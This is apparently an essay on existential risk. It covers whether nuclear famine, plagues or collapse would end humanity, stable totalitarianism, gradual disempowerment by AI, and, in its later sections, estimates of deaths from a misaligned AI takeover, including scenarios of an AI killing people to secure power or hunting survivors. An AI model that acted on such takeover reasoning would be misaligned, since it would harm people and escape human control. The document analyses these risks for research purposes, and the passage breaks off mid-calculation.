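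The policy makes the future worse on average. The numbers are chosen to produce this result, and if the dictatorship were half as likely, the policy would be well worth adopting. Whether any real policy is like this depends on how likely such terrible futures are and how much happiness it takes to outweigh extreme suffering. Even people who agree about the likelihood disagree about how much happiness is enough.

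Bostrom partly concedes the point, saying it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad, since one could prevent another that would have been worse. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view could therefore regard painless extinction as a lesser disaster if it prevented an eternity of torment. In practice, that person could still oppose most causes of extinction, because plagues and wars cause great suffering.

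The difficulty is worse if suffering outweighs happiness in the future. Suppose the expected value of the future is −20 and extinction is still worth 0. With α at 0.5, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.5 × (−20 − 0), or −10. An event that changes nothing, such as a sneeze, causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −10, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Extinction would not count, because it would cause a "loss" of −20, which is less than −10.

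Greaves does not claim that the formula works here. She assumes from the start that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that anyone who disagrees will need a different benchmark. She thinks they would still have a use for the general idea of an existential catastrophe, because most of them would agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover is one. They could measure other disasters against that takeover instead of extinction.

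Her condition of permanence may be less suitable for people whose main concern is suffering. It would exclude the sadist who tortures an astronomical number of people for a century, and they could reasonably regard that as one of the worst events imaginable, however good the world became afterwards.

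## Whether billions of deaths would lead to extinction or permanent collapse

Some people care mainly about humanity's potential, or agree with Parfit that killing everybody is far worse than killing 99 per cent. They need to know how likely it is that a disaster that killed billions would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

Humans would go extinct only if the disaster or its after-effects reached every group that could otherwise support itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a Cambridge review of possible causes, points out that people live in a wide range of environments, and that extinction would require any survivors to be unable to sustain themselves or have children. A collapse would be permanent only if something stopped all the survivors' descendants from rebuilding for as long as Earth stayed habitable. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need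 not bring back today's institutions or technologies, so a world without aeroplanes or stock exchanges might still have recovered.

### What could kill everybody

ÓhÉigeartaigh finds few hazards that could plausibly kill everybody on their own. The largest natural disasters are very rare. An asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, might cause extinction, although some researchers think a few human populations would survive. Other researchers calculated from the survival of the genus *Homo* that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that this figure leaves out how such hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

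ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic that kills everyone. The disease would have to reach almost every human and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Engineered organisms are harder to rule out. In 2024, a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop such bacteria. A very capable AI system that was indifferent to human survival might change the environment enough to kill everybody. On climate change, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while Kemp and colleagues think that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

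### Famine after a nuclear war

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it could easily cause a gigadeath. Most of the victims would probably starve, because burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. He cites a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

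Xia's team put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight in models of crops and fisheries. They then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war, once stored food had run out. The table gives three of the six cases.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years |
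|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest simulated war, the world's harvest of staple crops falls by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. But about a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation, which uses the 2010 population, would still have food, even if none of the people killed by the bombs were also counted as starving. Australia does unusually well because its simulated wheat harvest shrinks only slightly or even grows.

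The estimates depend on what people do after the war. Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, which may overstate the famine. They also assumed that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible, and left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which may understate it. A rival group led by Jon Reisner expects the fires to produce and spread less soot, so it predicts less severe outcomes.

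*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) considers damage to the ozone layer, which these earlier models leave out. As the soot cleared and sunlight returned, the damaged ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light, which could harm crops, livestock and sea life. Few studies have examined the effect on ecosystems in a nuclear winter, so nobody can yet say how much it would add to the famine.

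*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which all farming stops at once and cannot restart. It finds that at least some countries might be able to start making enough food in factories before their stores ran out. Feeding the whole United States this way would take about 16 per cent of its yearly natural gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. If the disaster came when food stores were at their lowest, there might not be time to build the factories. The plan also needs gas fields, power stations and building firms, so it would be more useful to a country that had not been bombed.

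### Rodriguez's case for survival

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers what could happen after the point where the famine models end. She supposes that the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems have all failed for more than six months, and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

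| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. A disaster would have to kill at least 99.999 per cent of humanity to reach that range.

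Survivors would have the food left in the shops, warehouses and grain stores of a much larger population. Rodriguez estimates these supplies would last several billion people a year at most, but might last a few hundred million people a decade. She calls this period the "grace period", during which people could learn to farm and fish. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people now live by subsistence farming.

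The damage would also be uneven. After a war between the United States and Russia, she expects the Northern Hemisphere to cool by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius and the Southern by 5 to 10, so some farming could continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand. She scales down an older fallout estimate to match today's arsenals and calculates that lethal contamination would cover at most 7.5 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Even 800,000 people scattered across the world in bands of ten could find each other. By her rough estimate, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet the next.

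People who lose their usual supplies sometimes die in places where others live comfortably. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. In the Australian desert, explorers were harmed by eating nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless prepared correctly. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the skills these expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of them. This is somewhat reassuring, although finding a skill in a handbook is much easier than using it.

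Her readers disagreed about the mildest case. One thought collapse made no sense in that case, because each survivor would have twice as much farmland, fuel and machinery as before. Another thought workers would stay at home for fear of infection, so industry would stop.

Little research has been done on whether billions of deaths would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, published by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation where she then worked, suggests that she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Yet she reports spending only an hour or two on whether survivors would destroy each other and about an hour on whether scattered groups would be too small to last, and she calls the post a first step.

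### Plagues, bottlenecks and the smallest viable population

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in about five years. Whole villages emptied, but kingdoms and towns survived. Workers became so scarce that wages rose, and in 1351 the English Parliament passed a law to hold them down. One of Rodriguez's readers points out that food production per survivor did not break down. This is good evidence that a society can lose much of its population without collapsing. But the plague left barns, ploughs and oxen intact, and most of the survivors already knew how to farm.

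Disease did far worse damage in the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the Indigenous population. Even losses on that scale did not lead to extinction, and the survivors' descendants are alive today. But many Indigenous societies never recovered their independence, because conquest followed the epidemics. After a worldwide disaster, there would be no untouched continent from which conquerors or help could come.

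Some researchers have claimed that humanity once came close to extinction, but these claims are disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes it unlikely that the Toba supervolcano, which erupted about 74,000 years ago in what is now Indonesia, killed almost everyone. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues used the genomes of living people to propose that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists have since argued that this result may come from the statistical method.

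A real population bottleneck would also be weaker evidence of human resilience than it seems. If our ancestors had died out, nobody would be here to study their genes, so we would find that they survived whether their odds had been good or terrible.

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. This is the smallest population with enough genetic variety to repopulate Earth. A smaller one would have more inherited disease but would not be certain to go extinct. She mentions that the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But those 350 people lived among much larger populations that grew food, traded and kept order.

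Conservation biologists often put the minimum viable population of other species in the thousands, because they allow for bad winters, epidemics and bad luck as well as inbreeding. A group of 500 people might have enough genetic variety and still starve after two failed harvests.

### Independent groups and shared causes

Rodriguez's argument depends heavily on survivors being scattered, so that what kills one group leaves others alone. Suppose that a disaster kills 99.9 per cent of eight billion people and leaves eight million, in 20 isolated groups of 400,000. If each group has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is

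0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million. Now add a 5 per cent chance of some shared cause that kills every group. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.050001

The chance of extinction is now about 50,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Doubling the number of groups would hardly change it, but cutting the chance of the shared cause from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce it by four-fifths.

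Rodriguez makes similar calculations with far gloomier assumptions about each group. If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 larger groups, it would be 45 per cent. She warns that these figures assume the groups' fates are independent and will be too low if they are linked.

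Several things could endanger many groups of survivors at once. A nuclear winter would cool every group's fields, even if some cooled more than others. A disease might persist wherever people met. If only one region remained habitable, such as part of Australia, a single drought or attack could affect everyone. One of Rodriguez's readers thinks the risk of extinction through war comes mostly from a future with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of robotic drones that hunt survivors. Isolation would give little protection against such drones.

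Uncertainty about how hard survival would be raises the estimated chance of extinction, just as a shared cause does. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that each of the 20 groups has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, but allow a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 99 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, the chance that all 20 groups die out is 82 per cent. The overall chance of extinction is then about 8 per cent, even though no single event strikes every group. A 10 per cent allowance for error seems modest, since nobody has observed a modern population trying to survive without modern systems.

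### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez does not consider permanent stagnation, or a second catastrophe that kills all the survivors' descendants centuries later. So her conclusion that direct extinction is unlikely could be right even if most collapses were permanent.

History gives some reason to expect recovery. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, and cities and writing also arose more than once. With hundreds of millions of years available, people would probably develop all three again. The Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence. It began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so we can't tell whether it was bound to happen or was a fluke.

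Pessimists argue that a second industrial revolution would be harder than the first. Britain's relied on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal and oil. Survivors would, however, find cities full of metal that earlier societies had to mine and smelt. They could also make charcoal and build water mills, though forests would limit how much steel they could produce. Scarce fuel might therefore delay industry's return or keep it smaller without preventing it. But the shortage would affect every group of survivors, so having many groups would help less than it does against a local famine.

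Survivors might also lose scientific and technical knowledge. Libraries would hold far more science than any earlier society had, but paper rots and hard disks fail. A manual for making computer chips is useless without the hundreds of other factories that supply the materials, and after three generations of subsistence farming, few people may be able to follow it. Still, the survivors' children would grow up knowing that germs cause disease and that steam can drive an engine, which took earlier people thousands of years to discover.

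The longer recovery takes, the more time there is for something else to go wrong. If a small and scattered humanity had a 1 per cent chance of dying out each century, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a thousand years, and a 63 per cent chance within ten thousand. At the natural extinction rate of less than one in 870,000 a year, the chance over ten thousand years would be at most about 1 per cent. A slow recovery is therefore dangerous only if the survivors face a much higher risk of extinction than our distant ancestors did.

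The world might well be less safe after billions of deaths. Global warming would continue for some time after factories stopped, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a world struggling with the effects of nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. Rodriguez expects violence to subside once the survivors have enough food. Her readers reply that people also fight for power and revenge, and that two groups that both want peace may still go to war because each fears the other will strike first.

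One reader suggests that some survivors might regain the use of nuclear or biological weapons before rebuilding law and order. A partial collapse could then be more dangerous than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes such combinations of threats seriously but still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for them. The evidence gives much less reason to be confident that civilisation would recover than that some people would survive.

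### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everybody. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is

P(a catastrophe starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it causes extinction, if it becomes global)

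In one example, terrorists release an engineered virus that eventually kills everyone. Prevention fails because a small group wants to do harm. Response fails because the infection spreads from a few cases to a worldwide pandemic. Resilience fails because the virus reaches even isolated communities.

If the three probabilities are 10, 20 and 1 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. Each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so they can be multiplied even if the layers are not independent. Bad global governance, for instance, could raise all three. *Defense in depth*, an online reference entry on the model, explains that halving any one of the probabilities halves the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significant amounts on every layer.

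That advice is about extinction, and the calculation for gigadeath is different. In the example, a global catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance. A network of refuges that saved a few thousand people might halve the chance of extinction, but the catastrophe would be just as likely and would kill almost as many people.

The model also doesn't treat permanent collapse as a separate outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill everybody "or prevent a long-term recovery". But people who never recovered might live as farmers or foragers for a million years before they died out. Food stores could keep them alive, but they might need tools, fuel and technical manuals to rebuild. If one in ten of the global catastrophes that humanity survived led to permanent collapse, the chance of permanent collapse would be about 0.2 per cent, ten times the chance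 of extinction.

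## Whether humanity's future could be lost while people live on

Permanent collapse would follow an obvious disaster. But humanity might also lose most of its future while cities still stand and people eat well, if a dictatorship permanently took over the world or AI systems gradually came to run it. AI systems might also seize power suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive that, and about how much would be left for survivors who had lost all influence.

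### A dictatorship that never ends

Greaves and Ord assume that the dictatorships they describe are permanent. The economist Caplan (2008) asked in *The totalitarian threat* whether a real one could last. He was writing about governments that try to turn people into willing servants of their rulers. He says that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks that only a small fraction of this brutality was needed to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to change how people behaved. A regime that cared only about keeping power could therefore last without killing nearly as many people.

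The worst regimes of that century did not last long. In extracts from the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky. If they were bound to be brief, he thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk.

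80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of a totalitarian regime's downfall. New technology or a world government might remove all three.

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What might remove this limit |
|---|---|---|
| War with other states | Nazi Germany, 1945 | A single world government |
| Resistance | Romania, 1989, where the army joined the uprising | Mass surveillance and automated soldiers |
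| Succession | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | Much longer lives for rulers, or AI that enforces a dead ruler's orders |

Caplan considers succession the key to a regime's survival, because new leaders have to believe in the system as firmly as the old ones did. Keeping out foreign ideas would help, but a country that does so falls dangerously behind its rivals. As long as free countries exist, future leaders have to learn from them and may lose their faith. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could isolate everybody. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is any movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

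If each leader rules for 30 years, a regime needs about 33 successful handovers of power to last a thousand years. It has roughly an even chance of lasting that long if each handover has a 2 per cent chance of failing. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it would need to get through about 33,000 handovers, each with only a one in 48,000 chance of failing. No human institution has come close to that record, though a ruler who never aged would not need successors.

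Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, explains that people overthrow a government when enough of those who could fight agree to rebel, so a government can protect itself by stopping them from discussing rebellion. It can control schools and news media, hide spies among the population, and pack people together so densely that somebody always overhears. It also has to do the same to its own officials. In the past this took huge numbers of informers, but cheap AI surveillance would need far fewer.

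Caplan reports on Econlib (2008) that he put a 5 per cent chance on a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. He calls this guesswork, and 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower. Even if Caplan is right, someone who cares mainly about humanity's potential could regard a dictatorship that fell after a thousand years as a brief delay, however terrible it was for the people under it. Caplan's figure implies that the chance of a permanent dictatorship is below 5 per cent, but he doesn't estimate how far below.

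One Econlib reader suggested ancient Egypt as a tyranny that lasted thousands of years because no outside pressure forced it to change. But Egypt had about thirty dynasties, some of them foreign, so its style of government survived even though particular regimes kept falling. Another reader thought that a world dictator would lack a foreign enemy, which dictators often use to justify their powers. A world government could also split into rival parts. North Korea gives more support to Caplan's fear. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice while keeping out most foreign influence, but three generations are too few to show that a regime could last forever.

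### How people could lose influence without a coup

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people to function. AI could end that dependence without anybody seizing power.

People sometimes steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also influence them because their work is needed. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. If AI systems did most jobs better and more cheaply, workers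 would lose most of that income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Automating the police would also remove a check that has restrained even tyrants, the possibility that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could outlive the people it destroyed.

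This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in command may fear defeat by one with faster machines. Young people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Prosperity could also hide the danger. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

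As a remedy, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people's living standards for as long as the government chose to keep paying. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would give the government more power over them.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people may be richer and safer than today but have a shrinking share of economic and political power. Suppose people own the whole economy, and their wealth then grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. They would own 1 per cent of it and could buy ten times as much as before, but they would have little say in how the rest is used. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.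 That could end in extinction, even if people prospered at first.

### Whether the disaster has to be a single event

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs weaken society over time, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

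Her accumulative hypothesis ends with a collapse, whereas in gradual disempowerment people could lose their influence while the economy kept growing. So, as with a nuclear war, one must ask what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. A slow decline might leave them better off than a war would, with libraries and factories intact. But they would have to rebuild among the AI systems that had helped to cause the collapse.

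Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". This view is hard to reconcile with a slow loss. If ten successive changes each destroy 10 per cent of the remaining value, the future keeps only 35 per cent of its original value, although no single change comes near a threshold of 50 per cent. None of the changes is the decisive moment, so it is sensible to count the whole series as the disaster.

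### What would make the loss permanent

People can rely on AI without losing control of the future. In their unreviewed preprint, Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Under this test, they can keep that influence without supervising every machine or understanding how it works, as long as their institutions can still challenge important decisions, change the goals that AI systems pursue and revise the arrangements under which those systems work.

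A city could leave its power grid to AI for decades without failing the test, as long as the council could change the system's instructions or replace it. The council would be in a worse position if no engineer could run the grid, every alternative supplier had closed, and it had to ask the same AI whether anything was wrong. This dependence would be dangerous but might not be permanent, since people could perhaps relearn the skills in ten years. It would be permanent only if something stopped them from ever doing so.

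Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (strong influence), a society at 0.1 might be recovering, while one at 0.6 might be very likely to lose its remaining influence permanently. A survey showing that voters feel powerless would be evidence about their current influence, but weak evidence about whether they could regain what they had lost.

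The possibility of a slow loss changes how one should add up the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe also happens:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and Q is 80 per cent, the first part is 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people lose their influence for ever without any catastrophe, the total is 5 per cent. A forecaster who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of this total.

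### Whether people would stop it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in these gradual scenarios hardly react to what is happening to them. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process, including political movements, strikes and revolts. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites broke the power looms that threatened their livelihoods, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better at organising because many of them are highly skilled. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

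The historical evidence for this is mixed. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. American screenwriters won contractual limits on the use of AI in 2023, but they did it by striking while the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance would work best early, when factories and police forces still depend on people, but that may also be when wages are rising and few people see a reason to resist.

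The differences between countries seem a stronger objection. A country that kept people in charge could show the others that it was possible, and its citizens would not have to wait for the rest of the world to agree. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that it might fall behind militarily and economically. How serious that problem is depends on how far behind it would fall. Many countries could afford to keep people in charge if it made their economies 2 per cent smaller, but few would try if it left their armies helpless.

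Institutions can also outlive the conditions that produced them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, partly because it was one before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. These cases suggest that people who are no longer economically necessary can keep their rights. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and no country has had a population in which almost nobody's work was necessary.

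A different objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that an AI system that shared human aims might handle difficult problems better and so increase people's effective control over events, and that refusing to hand over to it could be "a grave mistake". It also asks whether people could deal with problems as they emerge. Its guess is that such problems are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend).

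Some philosophers question whether losing control is always bad. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Sven Nyholm, who challenges the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that it matters who had control. A cruel dictator losing control of society to AI is very different from a democratic public losing it.

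These are good reasons not to treat every transfer of power as a disaster, but they are weaker reasons to be relaxed about one that nobody can undo. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control for a few hours and can choose another doctor afterwards. If she were giving up control for life, and for all her descendants, she would need to be far more certain that the surgeon was competent and meant well. Dealing with problems as they emerge also works only if people notice them while they can still act.

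### Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody on Earth. Developers cannot choose the goals such systems end up with after training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that hardly any goal an AI might have would be best served by keeping healthy, free people around, and that it would use Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the same conclusion and adds that leaving people alive would be risky because they are clever opponents who might build a rival AI. One commenter on the post thought a takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50 than 99 per cent.

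Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate from those who expect survivors, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

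Greenblatt's definitions differ somewhat from the ordinary ones. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their minds without consent so thoroughly that they become someone else, even if their bodies live on. People who agreed to let an AI copy their minds into a computer still count as alive, even if their bodies are gone. If everyone agreed to this, no humans would remain biologically alive, but Greenblatt would not call it extinction.

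| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the AI's industry | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or do something as bad | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | Not given, but about 25% die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt thinks the largest danger is industrial expansion. An AI that covered the planet with factories and power plants might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and people would die even if the AI was not hostile to them. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Through that delay, the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. It could also keep people alive in a shelter while destroying the biosphere.

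An AI that cared about people only slightly might therefore let them live. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would care at least slightly or have some outside reason to act as though it did. He allows a 20 per cent chance that this would not be enough, because the AI is too impatient to accept the delay, several AIs are racing each other, or the AI never acts on such a minor aim. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 per cent chance of survival, or about 70. He raises this a little because the AI might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand so fast, which leaves the 25 per cent chance of mass death from industry in the table.

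A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that an AI that cares slightly about humans need not give up a slight share of its resources for them. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling one per cent of the larder with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living humanity to a dead one and still prefer one more galaxy to either. Greenblatt replies that by slight care he means a willingness to make small sacrifices when the choice arises, and that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Other readers answer that people think this way because they are bad at grasping huge quantities, and that a superintelligence need not have the same weakness.

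A comment on Redwood Research's blog describes an AI that counts each killing as a loss of 1 and each star it can use for its own ends as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. If it could reach four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, a billionth of the total would be 400 billion stars, so it would spare humanity only if doing so meant giving up less than about one part in 50 trillion. Greenblatt expects the share given up to be well under a billionth, but nobody knows whether it would be below one part in 50 trillion.

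The AI might also keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing humanity. Greenblatt also considers "acausal" trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other will behave. The commenter on Redwood's blog puts the chance that trade with aliens would save humanity at only 5 to 10 per cent, because the aliens would have to be kind in such a specific way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for the loss of humanity. Greenblatt's argument requires only a tiny fraction of powerful beings to care, which is a much easier condition to meet, but both estimates are close to pure guesswork.

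An AI's slight care for humans would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. The AI might kill most people to make victory more certain, or because survivors would threaten its hold on power. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because winning without mass killing would be harder for it. Earlier failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people, for example by causing a pandemic. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing.

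In its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND Corporation examined whether an AI could in practice kill everybody with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it "wouldn't be that easy". According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause it and thought pandemics were a bigger threat. This agrees with the evidence from famine and plague that some people tend to survive.

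But that evidence comes from disasters that stop. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in full control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to finish. It could order some people to kill others, or trick a small group into building weapons. Scattering would not protect survivors from an AI that hunted every group. RAND's study is therefore better evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone while people still controlled armies and governments than about what would happen after people lost that control.

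The RAND researchers also concluded that an AI would need to aim for human extinction to cause it. That is reasonable for an attack with weapons, but the largest cause of death in Greenblatt's account needs no such aim, because people would die as a side effect of the AI pursuing something else.

The chance of extinction after a takeover is therefore very uncertain, but expecting survivors doesn't answer the case against building such an AI. *Levels of Doom* points out that many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still apply if AIs cared just enough about humanity to preserve it in some form, and would then suggest that disempowerment, or something worse, was nearly inevitable. Greenblatt agrees that survivors would be powerless and that the future would probably be much less good. He doesn't think people should act very differently now if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent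 rather than 90 per cent.

People who care mainly about humanity's potential may see little difference between a takeover that kills nobody and one that kills all eight billion people. But if only harm to living people counts, the second is far worse. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be a catastrophe therefore has to show that it would be bad even if nobody died.

### Who loses in a prosperous world that humans do not run

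Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world, and everybody has a long, healthy and comfortable life. On a person-affecting view, this is a disaster only for people who mind having no influence, and perhaps not a large one even for them. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people already feel disempowered but all right. The non-identity problem also makes it hard to say that the takeover was worse for anyone born long afterwards.

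People who value humanity for its own sake might also find much to be glad about. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Their artists have modern tools and can reach far more people than before, but the cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human language, music and moral argument could flourish in the same way under AI. Frick's reasons for preserving humanity would then give us little to complain about, though anyone who thinks self-government is part of what makes humanity valuable would disagree.

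Whether it would be an existential disaster in the sense of lost potential depends mostly on what the AIs did with everything people no longer controlled. Suppose a future in human hands has an expected value of 60, because people might waste their opportunities. Suppose also that, after disempowerment, there is a 10 per cent chance that the AIs create something worth 80 and a 90 per cent chance that they leave only a comfortable human corner worth 1. The expected value is then

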